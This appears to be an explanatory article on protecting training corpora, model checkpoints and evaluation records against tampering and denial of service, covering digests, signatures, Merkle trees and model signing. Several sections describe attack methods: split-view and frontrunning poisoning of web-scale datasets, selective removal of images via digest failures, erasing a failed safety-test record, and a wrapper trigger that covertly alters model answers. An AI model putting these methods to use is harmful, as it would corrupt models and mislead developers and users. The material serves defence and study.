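# Tamper detection and denial of service for stored training data, model checkpoints and evaluation records

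## What can go wrong with a stored file, and what a check can show

Tamper detection means attaching cryptographic evidence to a file so that anyone who later fetches it will notice if someone has altered or forged it. Machine learning projects particularly need this because they keep very large files for months or years, often on other people's machines, and act on them long after anyone last looked at them closely. Projects also need availability, which means that a reader who asks for a file receives it in usable time. Any attack on availability is a denial of service. Cryptography can guarantee detection under fairly mild assumptions, but no assumptions allow it to guarantee availability.

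An artefact here is a file, or set of files, that a project relies on, and three kinds matter. A corpus is the collection of text, images or other examples on which a model trains. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), often with the optimiser state needed to resume an interrupted run. An evaluation record is the stored evidence of a test: prompts, transcripts, tool calls, scores and configuration. Each artefact has a writer who produces it, a store that keeps it and a reader who fetches and checks it. One company may fill all three roles, as when a laboratory saves a checkpoint to its own disks and reloads it after a crash. The roles may also fall to unconnected parties, as when a student downloads a university's corpus from a commercial mirror, a server that hosts copies of other people's files.

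### Attacks on a stored file

Software distribution has the same three roles, and engineers have catalogued the attacks on it for longer. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from an open-source project that protects software updates, lists ten, and several carry over directly to machine learning artefacts. The ones that matter most for a stored file are these:

- Alteration: someone changes an existing artefact, for instance by adjusting a few thousand weights in a checkpoint so that the model misreads one kind of image.
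- Forgery: someone makes a new artefact and passes it off as another party's work, such as an evaluation record, in a laboratory's name, of a test that nobody ran.
- Rollback: the store serves an old but genuine version as if it were current, such as last spring's corpus from before its maintainers took out personal data.
- Equivocation: the store shows different readers different valid versions of what should be one record. The auditor's copy of an evaluation log ends on Tuesday, and the developer's copy includes Wednesday's failed run.
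- Deletion: an intruder with an administrator's password erases the only copy of a set of transcripts.
- Withholding: the store still has the file but does not send it. A mirror might time out whenever one particular customer asks.
- Flooding: a server answers a download request with a stream of data that never ends, until the reader's disk or memory fills up. Flooding also works in the other direction, when junk requests keep an honest store too busy to answer real ones.

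Getting into the store's position can be easy. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues studied ten popular package managers, the programs that fetch and install software from repositories. All ten had weaknesses that a malicious mirror could exploit, despite their security mechanisms, and the researchers used false credentials to obtain an official mirror from all five distributions they tried. Attackers also break into honest stores. In 2003 an intruder used a stolen password and a flaw in the operating system's kernel to take over the main source-code and web servers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. The administrators froze development for several days while they improvised manual checks for damage. Much of that delay came from not knowing which files were still sound, something a digest lets administrators check in seconds.

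### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. The common function SHA-256 returns a 32-byte digest, whether the input is a sentence or a 40-gigabyte checkpoint. *Hash Functions*, a page from the American standards institute NIST, sets out the properties such a function should have. Two of them matter most for stored files. Second-preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest.

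The attacker's task depends on who chooses the files. A store operator who wants to replace a checkpoint received from someone else must find a different file that matches the existing digest, which is the second-preimage problem. A contributor who prepares the original file could instead make two files with the same digest, submit the harmless one for review, and swap in the other after approval. Collision resistance prevents this, but it is the weaker guarantee. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions, meaning an attacker would need around 2¹²⁸ operations. Its strength against second preimages is 256 bits minus a small correction for long inputs, which leaves about 230 bits for a five-gigabyte file.

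A digest identifies a file's bytes but does not show who produced them. One remedy is a message authentication code, a short value that the writer computes from the file and a secret key. The reader, who holds the same key, recomputes the value and compares the two. *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) covers HMAC, the usual construction, which builds the code from a hash function. However, anyone who can check such a code can also make one. This is harmless when a laboratory reloads its own checkpoints from a rented disk, but it is a serious flaw for an evaluation record. An auditor who holds the key could have written the record, so the code does not prove to a third party who wrote it.

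Digital signatures remove this difficulty. The writer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Signatures must be unforgeable, meaning that an attacker who has seen the writer's signatures on many messages, including messages the attacker chose, still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new one. The writer can sign a manifest, which lists an artefact's files with the digest of each, instead of signing every file.

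Suppose a 40-gigabyte checkpoint comes as eight files of five gigabytes each. The writer hashes each file, lists the digests in a manifest beside the file names and sizes, and signs the manifest. The eight digests take up 256 bytes in total. A reader verifies the signature, hashes each file as it arrives, and compares the result with the file's digest in the manifest.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, condenses the list further. The writer joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, so that d₁₂ = H(d₁ ‖ d₂), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The eight digests give four, the four give two, and the last two give a single root R. To show that the third file belongs to the checkpoint, the store sends the file and three sibling digests: d₄, d₁₂ and d₅₆₇₈. The reader hashes the file to get d₃ and then computes:

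- d₃₄ = H(d₃ ‖ d₄)
- d₁₂₃₄ = H(d₁₂ ‖ d₃₄)
- R = H(d₁₂₃₄ ‖ d₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the root that the writer signed, the file is the right one. The order of the halves at each step fixes the position, so a store that sends the genuine fifth file in place of the third fails the check. (Practical designs also hash files and pairs in slightly different ways, so that nobody can present a pair of digests as if it were a file.)

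With eight files, the proof saves very little space, since it takes 96 bytes and the full list of digests takes only 256. The saving grows with the number of files. For a corpus of about a million images, the list of digests takes about 33 megabytes, while the proof for one image takes 20 digests, or 640 bytes. When the writer replaces one image, only the digests on the path from that image to the root change.

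Most of these techniques are decades old. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) applied them to machine learning. It proposes VAMP, a system that attaches signed manifests to datasets, training software, models and test sets. For large datasets, the manifest can hold a digest for each fixed-length chunk or for each minibatch, the small group of examples that a training program processes in one step. This lets a program check data during training. But developers often settle on a minibatch size only after experimenting, so whoever writes the manifest has to compute a separate set of minibatch digests for every size the developers might choose.

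### Detection with a guarantee, delivery without one

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a network file system built on the idea that a reader need not trust the store. Its users can detect unauthorised changes even when the attacker operates the server.

Let B be the file that the writer produced, and let d = H(B) be the digest that the reader already holds. The store sends bytes B′, which its operator can choose freely. The reader computes H(B′) and rejects the bytes if the result differs from d. If the result equals d, either B′ is B or the operator has found a second input with the digest d, which second-preimage resistance makes infeasible. So the reader either accepts the right bytes or rejects what was sent, regardless of how well the store patches its machines or vets its staff.

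A reader who has a public key instead of a digest first verifies the signature on the manifest, and then compares the files with the digests in it. To get false bytes accepted, an attacker must either forge a signature or find a second preimage. But the check now shows only that the writer signed the bytes at some time. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the system of that name, points out that the server can therefore return an old signed value, or a genuine signed value under the wrong name. Putting the name inside the signed message prevents the second problem. Guarding against old versions, and against conflicting versions for different readers, requires further measures such as version numbers, expiry dates and having readers compare what they received.

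Li and colleagues proved the guarantee of their SUNDR protocol on the assumption that nobody can forge signatures or find hash collisions. If the guarantee fails, they argue, either someone has broken the cryptography, the software departs from the protocol, or the designers made a mistake in translating ordinary file operations into the protocol's own. With a modern hash function, faulty software seems by far the most likely cause. But the cryptographic assumption can stop holding over time, as it did for SUNDR. The protocol relied on SHA-1, which its designers described in 2004 as believed to be secure. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, and now rates its collision resistance below 80 bits. Anyone who archives checkpoints for a decade should expect to compute new digests with a newer hash function while the old ones can still be trusted.

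Even on a 3 GHz Pentium IV, a SUNDR client took only about 150 microseconds to sign and 100 to verify. The extra messages between client and server added more time. Committing a new version of a software package took 38.9 seconds, compared with 15.7 on NFS, the ordinary network file system of the time. A reader who fetches a finished checkpoint avoids most of those exchanges, so the added time is mainly spent hashing the files.

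A digest lets a reader reject altered data, but it cannot make the store return the data. According to the MIT notes, the server cannot misrepresent content but "can ignore a put or get" (a request to save or return a value). Better cryptography would not change this, because the store can always send nothing.

Computer scientists have a general distinction that fits here. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of runs that it permits. Informally, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. Their exact definitions turn on whether a bad start is beyond repair:

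- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning α such that no continuation β puts αβ in P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P.

"The reader never accepts bytes that the writer did not sign" is a safety property. If it fails, it fails at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the acceptance. "Every request for the checkpoint eventually succeeds" is a liveness property, and guaranteed service is one of Alpern and Schneider's examples. However long a reader has waited, the file might still arrive, so the reader can't prove after any finite wait that the property has failed. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A project wants its readers to get the right file eventually, which is a liveness property,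 and never to accept a wrong one, which is a safety property.

A training team wants its checkpoint within, say, an hour, and a deadline like this changes how availability is classified. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) points out that availability with a maximum waiting time is a safety property, since a reader can identify the moment the store violated it. Even so, a program may not be able to enforce the deadline the way it enforces a signature check.

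A check cannot make a store send a file. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating the actions that a monitoring program can block from those that it can only observe. One of its example rules forbids logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by blocking logins. Another rule requires delivery within three time units of a request. That rule is broken at the fourth tick of the clock, which a monitor cannot stop, so it can only record that the delivery is late. This seems to be the more useful distinction for stored files. A reader can always refuse to accept a file, but if the store does not send one, the reader can only notice that it has not arrived. The goal of The Update Framework reflects this limit. A client under attack will not always get its update, but it should be able to recognise that it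 may be missing one.

### Refusing the file or using it anyway

A program that reads artefacts needs a rule for what to do when a check fails or is missing. It can fail closed, which means refusing the artefact, or fail open, which means using it anyway, perhaps after printing a warning. An attacker can easily exploit either rule, by damaging an artefact so that a program that fails closed refuses it, or by altering an artefact that a program that fails open will still use.

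Suppose the program that reads the eight-file checkpoint fails closed, and an attacker with write access to the store flips one bit out of 320 billion, in the third file. The digest no longer matches, so the program refuses the checkpoint and the training run does not resume. The integrity check therefore allows an attacker who wants disruption to cause an outage with a trivial edit, without a key or any understanding of the model.

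A reader that fails open, by contrast, can load a tampered file. If an attacker alters the weights and deletes the signature, a program with the rule "check the signature if there is one" finds none and loads the file. The rule does refuse bad signatures, but an attacker who can corrupt a file can usually delete the signature beside it. The check prevents this only if the reader is told beforehand that this writer signs everything, so that a missing signature counts as a failed one. In a repository where most files are unsigned, refusing unsigned files would block most of the repository, so people have a strong incentive to leave that rule switched off.

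Schneider's theory partly explains the appeal of refusing. Forbidding more runs can never break a safety property, so someone in doubt can always safely choose a stricter rule. He also notes that the strictest policy permits no runs at all.

For corpora and checkpoints, failing closed still looks like the better default. A refusal is visible, and the reader can try another copy, whereas altered weights may never be noticed once they are in use. Finer digests also reduce how much data the reader has to fetch again. With one digest per file, the reader keeps the seven good files and replaces only the third, and with one per chunk, the repair may take only a few megabytes. If the manifest records file sizes, the reader can also cut off an endless stream once it exceeds the expected length.

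Evaluation records are harder to handle because an attacker may want them discarded. Suppose a stored transcript shows a model failing a safety test. If the rule is to discard any record that fails its check, the attacker can get rid of the transcript by flipping one bit. A reader who rejects the record therefore has to treat the test as missing and run it again, rather than assume there was no bad result.

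### What a valid signature leaves open

These checks are reliable only if the reader already has the right digest or public key. If the digest is on the same web page as the download, an attacker who controls the page can replace both, and the check will pass. An encrypted connection does not prevent this. Justin Cappos, who leads The Update Framework, explained in eWeek's *How The Update Framework Improves Security of Software Updates* that the browser's padlock shows a secure connection to a server, but not whether someone has compromised that server. SUNDR's users get the key by a separate route and type it in when they connect. VAMP relies on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for who owns which key, so its users must trust those companies. The writer must also keep the private key secret, because an attacker who steals it can produce valid signatures.

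A check also doesn't show whether the content is any good. Stokes and colleagues present their system as a way to prevent poisoning, in which an attacker adds or changes training data to make the trained model misbehave. It does prevent poisoning by someone who changes the data after the writer has signed it. But if the poisoned examples were already in the corpus when the writer collected it, the manifest covers them too, and every later reader will verify them successfully. A false evaluation record signed by an authorised writer will also pass. Stokes and colleagues state that a system's integrity "is assured" once the hashes match, but this is true only if integrity means that the bytes are unchanged.

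A 32-byte digest cannot be used to rebuild five gigabytes of weights, so recovering a file that fails its check depends on someone having kept another copy. The digest does make it much easier to use any copy that is found. Li and colleagues observe that after a disaster a SUNDR server can recover data from the caches of its untrusted users, because every reader verifies the recovered data as before. Similarly, a project that has lost its main archive can take a checkpoint from a former employee's laptop or an unknown mirror, provided that the digest was kept somewhere safe.

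## Image corpora distributed as lists of links

The maintainers of many large image corpora publish only an index, in which each entry gives the web address of an image and a caption. Each reader downloads the images from the websites that host them. The images are therefore stored across millions of separate websites whose owners never agreed to preserve them. LAION-400M, an index from the German non-profit LAION, lists about 400 million images on 5.6 million domains.

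In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten corpora distributed as lists of links and found that anyone could cheaply buy control of a small part of each. They proposed publishing a digest for every image. Checking downloads against these digests stops the attack, but anyone who discards every image that doesn't match may lose most of the corpus.

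### Why maintainers publish links

Size is one reason to distribute an image corpus as a list of links. The images linked from LAION-5B, an index of 5.8 billion links, take up several hundred terabytes. The index for the English part of its current version takes up 467 gigabytes, which a university can afford to host.

The other reasons are legal. Other people own the copyright in most of the images, and many show private individuals. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that European and German law allow any organisation to publish links to public web content for research. For *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) extracted the text of 122 million documents from German university websites but released only links and descriptions, because European law is much less settled on sharing a corpus than on mining one.

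A list of links records each image's address and caption, but the image at that address can change later. Someone who downloads it months or years after the curator saw it may receive a quite different image with the original caption. For example, if an address showed a dog on a beach in 2021 and shows something else now, the new image is still paired with the caption "dog on a beach". Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this difference split-view poisoning.

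### Buying part of a corpus

The easiest way to take over an address is to wait for its domain name to expire. A website's operator rents the domain, and once the payments stop, anyone else can rent it and return whatever they like from the old addresses.

To find out how much of each corpus was exposed, Carlini and colleagues looked up its domains from two distant data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also had it for sale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. A buyer with 1,000 dollars could control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the corpus. The paper's table, which gives 2023 figures for thirteen corpora, has somewhat lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. For 60 dollars, a buyer could control 0.01%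 of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would also cover 0.01% of COYO-700M, which indexes 747 million images. An attacker may need fewer images than that, since replacing 1,000 was often sufficient in the researchers' simulation.

Older corpora are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could control 0.1% of it by buying expired domains for under 1,000 dollars. These domains had expired during the nearly one year its maintainers spent collecting the links.

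This attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers also measured how often such downloads happen. They bought six domains from each corpus, answered every request with a "not found" error and logged the traffic. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a corpus, sent requests to all six domains and requested little else. By this cautious count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

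They found no sign that anyone had done it. They checked every domain with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 corpus of 3.3 million images. Only one had both changed owners and begun to serve visibly different images, and its new owner was a speculator who showed every visitor an advertisement.

### A digest for every image

The defence is the usual digest check, applied to each image. The maintainer publishes a digest of each image beside its link, and the reader discards any image that does not match its digest. This prevents someone who buys an expired domain from substituting a different image.

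Two older corpora of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had digests when Carlini and colleagues began their work, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each corpus checked them. The maintainers of six larger corpora added digests after the researchers contacted them. These corpora were Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also kept a backup list of digests for some corpora, which is useful if someone alters an index and its digests together.

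They report that all six use SHA-256. However, when LAION (2024) announced a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, it named the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 is no longer collision resistant, but nobody has a practical way to find second preimages for it. Checking MD5 digests therefore still detects an image substituted by the buyer of an expired domain, but not one substituted by a website owner who prepared two images with the same digest before the maintainer computed it.

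A digest check also misses any change made to an image before its digest was computed. LAION computed its digests in March 2023 for a corpus it had assembled in the summer of 2022. Carlini and colleagues note that the original bytes of LAION-400M were never kept, so its digests presumably come from a later download. By April 2022, five months after the dataset's release, about 175 million of its images already differed measurably from the originals.

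Digests protect users only if the download program checks them. Most people who download these corpora use img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an option to it that checks digests, but according to PyPI's *img2dataset*, the program's page on the main public index of Python software, that option was still off by default in October 2026. The page recommends the option to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good. Someone who follows the basic instructions will therefore accept altered images without any check.

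By default, the program computes a SHA-256 digest of each image as it arrives and saves it in the metadata. But it then resizes and re-encodes the image, so the saved file matches neither that digest nor the published one. Anyone who wants to detect later tampering with their copy has to make a new manifest of the converted files.

LAION also used its digests to find links to illegal images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the index and obtained 16.2 million digests of known images and links, mostly from two child-protection organisations. It compared these with its own digests and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. LAION released the cleaned index in August 2024. For the eight months in between, readers could not get the corpus from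 LAION. Before the withdrawal, a reader who checked every digest would still have accepted any illegal image that had not changed.

Link-based corpora are still used. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, the page for LAION's cleaned English index lists 1,781 downloads in one month.

### How much a strict check throws away

Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, and in 2023 they downloaded the same links again. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A check that rejected every mismatch would therefore keep a third of the corpus, removing 1.8 million images on top of the 0.4 million already lost to dead links.

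Most of these changes were probably harmless. Websites often crop photographs to fit a new layout, replace them with sharper copies, or recompress them when moving to new software. The caption still fits, but the bytes differ, and a cryptographic digest does not show how large the change was.

The check's false alarms far outnumber the attacks it might catch. In 2023, 1,000 dollars would have bought control of at least 0.08% of this corpus, or about 2,600 images. If a buyer had poisoned all of them, a strict check would still have rejected about 700 other images for each poisoned one. A researcher who has never encountered a poisoned image would understandably leave the check off.

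Newer measurements cover different material but find similar losses. On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to download a sample of 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDF files from their index of German university sites. After weighting the sample to represent the whole index, they estimate that 36% of the pages and 40% of the PDFs can still be downloaded. They could download 75% of the pages from June 2025 but only 19% of those from February 2013. Some attempts failed because the sites now forbid automated downloads, so people may still be able to view those documents online.

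Of the PDFs that downloaded, 56% were identical to the archived file, which is 23% of all the PDFs in the index. Only 38% of the surviving Conceptual Captions images matched, perhaps because websites have more reason to reprocess images than PDFs.

RefinedGAW's identifiers are digests of the text extracted from each document rather than of the file itself. For PDFs, a neural network extracts the text from page images, and its output varies from run to run. Only 36% of the identical PDFs gave the stored text again, so a reader who enforced these identifiers would reject the other 64% even though nobody had altered them. Digests of the original bytes are therefore better for detecting tampering.

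*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives figures from a crawl of DataComp, another large collection of links with captions. The crawl fetched 76.1% of the images it attempted, and 39.6% were usable after decoding and quality filters. A minimum image size caused the largest loss after downloading. The figures don't show how many images had changed, so a strict digest check would probably have left fewer usable images.

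Maintainers can avoid the whole problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a corpus whose maintainers do this, which is possible because they understand the images to be in the public domain. Most web photographs are not, so maintainers of the larger corpora cannot simply do the same.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash gives the same or nearly the same output for images that look alike. A simple version shrinks the image to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, which makes 64 bits. Recompressing the image changes few or none of these bits. Someone downloading the images could then accept any whose hash is within a few bits of the published one, and would keep many of the 1.8 million changed images. COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash with each link.

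An attacker can exploit the same tolerance. Because a perceptual hash ignores fine detail, there are many ways to adjust a poisoned image's pixels so that its hash matches the recorded one. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled perceptual hashes like this, and conclude that switching to such a hash would save more of the corpus but would not meaningfully prevent poisoning. An attacker might not even need a different picture, since small changes to the original that mislead a model could pass the check anyway.

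The researchers looked for past attacks by checking both image similarity and whether the domain had changed hands. A download program could plausibly do the same, and accept an altered image only if it resembles the original and the domain still has its old owner. This would probably keep many of the images that a strict check rejects. But ownership records can be misleading. For example, two domains in Conceptual Captions seemed to have new owners when their records had only lapsed. The rule also would not protect against an intruder who breaks into a website that never changed hands.

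### Choosing which images go missing

Once a reader rejects images that don't match their recorded digests, an attacker who controls an address can no longer add new images to the corpus, but can still remove one by changing a single pixel so that it fails the check.

An attacker who wants to make images unavailable must target addresses that still work. Buying expired domains doesn't help, because the images on them are already missing. The attacker might own the website, break into it, or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the person downloading the images. They can choose targets from the published index, which lists each image's caption beside its address.

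Suppose a corpus has 2,000 photographs of a particular medicine bottle, 1,500 of them on one pharmacy's website. An intruder saves those 1,500 again at slightly lower quality, which changes their digests. The pharmacy and its customers notice nothing, but anyone who later downloads the corpus and checks digests will discard the altered photographs, leaving only 500 examples of the bottle for training. This loss is caused entirely by the check, because the altered photographs are still usable. The intruder could delete the photographs instead, but the pharmacy would probably notice and put them back.

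The attack is also hard for the reader to spot. In a corpus like Conceptual Captions, the 1,500 failures would be among 1.8 million others, most of which have innocent causes.

An intruder on an image server can keep images out of a downloaded dataset even if the downloader never checks digests. According to its PyPI page, img2dataset by default waits ten seconds for an image and doesn't retry a failed download, so an intruder can exclude an image by delaying the server's response. The program also skips any image sent with a header that opts it out of use by AI developers. Site owners have the right to send that header, but an intruder could add it without their consent.

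Carlini and colleagues counted the images that would fail a strict check but did not train a model on the ones that pass, so they did not measure how selective loss affects a model. The other figures available here concern accidental loss. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared 1,000 images that failed to download from CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links, with 1,000 that succeeded. The missing images were on average slightly larger, had slightly more detected faces and matched their captions slightly better, which suggests that link decay does not remove images quite at random. Comparing averages is a poor test for an attack, because an attacker could do far more harm to the coverage of one subject while barely changing the averages for the corpus.

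Some users of these corpora replace images that fail to download, which makes the loss harder to notice. *Theia* (2026) needed exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a link-based corpus of disasters and accidents. Its download program replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million that remained, so the total would be correct regardless of which images were missing. A more careful user would compare the captions of the failed images with those of the rest, and look for subjects or websites that fail unusually often. This takes little work, because the index keeps the caption of an image that no longer downloads and img2dataset records the status of each attempt.

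A reader could also try to fill the gaps with other people's copies, but most of those would fail the check too, because the usual download program resizes and re-encodes images. The copyright concerns that led maintainers to publish links also discourage people from sharing the images.

### Changes made just before a snapshot

A digest detects only changes made after someone computes it. Frontrunning poisoning, the second attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, happens before then. It targets corpora built from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

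Developers usually train on complete copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, rather than on the live site. Wikipedia released snapshots twice a month at the time of the study. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a page before they do, the vandalized version stays in that snapshot permanently. The copying program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given page.

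The researchers made no edits. They combined these predictions with eighteen months of editing history and estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned up to 6.5% of the documents in an English snapshot. Among the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They acknowledge that limits on editing speed and account bans would keep a real attacker well below these levels. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again on the pages that mattered.

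A digest computed after a malicious edit will match the altered snapshot, so it can't reveal the edit. Any defence therefore has to act before the digest is computed, and the researchers propose two such defences.

The first defense is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who cannot predict when a page will be copied has to keep the bad edit in place for the whole copying period. At the time, editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying lasts 24 hours, an edit made at a random time survives for roughly a tenth of that period, and the researchers calculate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. The protection is weaker if the attacker can use new accounts to keep restoring the edit.

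The second defense is to delay publication. Wikipedia would hold the snapshot for a day and apply only corrections made by trusted moderators in that time, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. On the English site, extending the review time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the published copy. A day's delay seems minor for a corpus that people will use for months.

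Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. Both defences still depend on someone recognising a bad edit, which is least likely on rarely visited pages and in languages with few moderators. An attacker could also make changes that look reasonable to a human reviewer and affect only a model trained on them, and more time for review would not help much against those.

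## Signed model checkpoints

The team that trains a model has every file of the checkpoint and can sign the whole set before anyone else handles it, unlike the maintainers of a link-based corpus, who do not hold the images. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program and Python library that can sign models of any size and file format. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

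A valid signature from this tool shows that a checkpoint's files are the ones a particular person or organisation signed. But few published models seem to have one, and many people run files that the publisher's signature does not cover.

### Signing the files

Suppose a company wants to release the 40-gigabyte checkpoint from earlier, with its eight weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer (the file that determines how the model splits text into units). The signing program first hashes every file in the directory. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the signer can choose SHA-256 or a similar function, BLAKE2. The program can also hash a large file in pieces, so several processor cores can work on it at once.

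It then writes the manifest and signs the whole list once. Signing each file separately would let an attacker mix genuine files, such as last year's configuration file and this year's weights, and each signature would still verify.

The company can sign a checkpoint with its own private key, with a key that a certificate authority vouches for, or with Sigstore, a free public signing service, which is the default. To use Sigstore, an employee logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signing key to that account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate's lifetime as just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, a searchable public list. Google recommends this method because the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace stolen ones.

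Finally, the program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a small separate file called the signature bundle, named model.sig by default. Because the bundle is separate, the same method works for every model format, and nobody has to modify the weights to add a signature.

### What a successful check establishes

A reader gives the program the downloaded directory, the bundle and the signer identity they expect, and the program checks the signature and the digests. In Red Hat's demonstration, a freshly signed model passed, but the same command reported a mismatch after the writer deleted the model's configuration file.

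The expected identity matters because anyone, including an attacker, can produce a valid signature with their own account. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a later release, explains that verification has no default settings because none would be sensible. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to accept only signatures made with the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com through IBM's own login service.

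A successful check shows that the files match the manifest and that someone who controlled the named key or account signed the manifest. With Sigstore, the log entry also shows when they signed it. The manifest covers every file in the directory at the time of signing, except paths that the signer excluded and some files that the version-control program git uses internally. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets among the files that one signature can cover.

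This wide coverage also causes false alarms. If the manifest includes a description page, correcting a spelling mistake on that page makes the check fail until the company signs again. IBM warns users that before verifying, they should download all the large files and make sure they have not added, removed or changed anything. As with image digests, people who keep seeing harmless failures may stop checking.

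A valid signature shows nothing about how good the model is. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A model with a backdoor planted before signing would also have a valid signature. CoSAI goes too far when it adds that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because the signature on a faulty model would be good evidence of who released it.

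CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed models as they were uploaded to Kaggle, a model-hosting site. This required no extra work from model authors, but such a signature can't reveal changes made before the upload.

In the Kaggle design, the site that distributes the model also confirms the uploader's identity. An intruder who controlled the site could therefore probably obtain a certificate in any uploader's name and use it to sign altered weights. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor changing a model holds only if the reader's evidence of the signer's identity comes from somewhere else.

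### Same weights, different behaviour

The answers users see depend on more than a model's weights. Most applications insert the user's question into a prompt template, a block of text with instructions and formatting, and many edit the model's answer before showing it. Adding "recommend our own products where possible" to the template changes the answers without changing any weights.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack on this layer and tried it on fifteen language and vision-language models. They changed a settings file and a wrapper, which is the script that prepares prompts and processes answers. The wrapper contained a harmless-looking marker, and the settings file contained a digest of the wrapper and a message authentication code computed from the marker. The wrapper recomputed both values as it ran, and altered the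 model's answer only if both matched those in the settings file. A reviewer who read only one of the files would have found little that looked suspicious.

The attack works only if the secret key for the authentication code is on the machine that runs the wrapper, so the attacker needs some influence over how the victim sets up the software. The researchers also tested simpler versions that put the trigger in just one of the files. These worked but were easy to spot.

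An OMS signature would expose a changed wrapper or settings file if the original publisher had included that file in the signed directory. But many developers keep their templates in the application's own code, which the model's signature doesn't cover. An attacker could also repackage the model and sign the new bundle. Anyone verifying that bundle would notice only if they required the original publisher's signature.

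A model saved under one version of a machine learning library may fail to load, or give different results, under the next. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a library that saves a record beside the model, containing the model's digest, the Python version and the versions of selected packages. Modelstamp compares this record with the current machine before anyone loads the model. This order is important because some model formats can run hidden code as they load.

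In fourteen controlled tests, Modelstamp flagged changes to the packages that mattered to the model and ignored changes to unrelated ones. But someone has to decide in advance which packages matter, and a new version number doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed. The optional authentication uses a shared key, and Dhekne's tests confirmed that anyone with the key can forge a record.

### Compressed copies

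Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the signed weights. A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on a laptop. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the copy. Its bytes differ from the original's, so the developer's signature cannot cover it.

Whoever makes the converted copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who made it, and a dishonest converter could sign a tampered copy. To confirm that a copy came from the signed weights, a reader has to repeat the conversion and compare digests.

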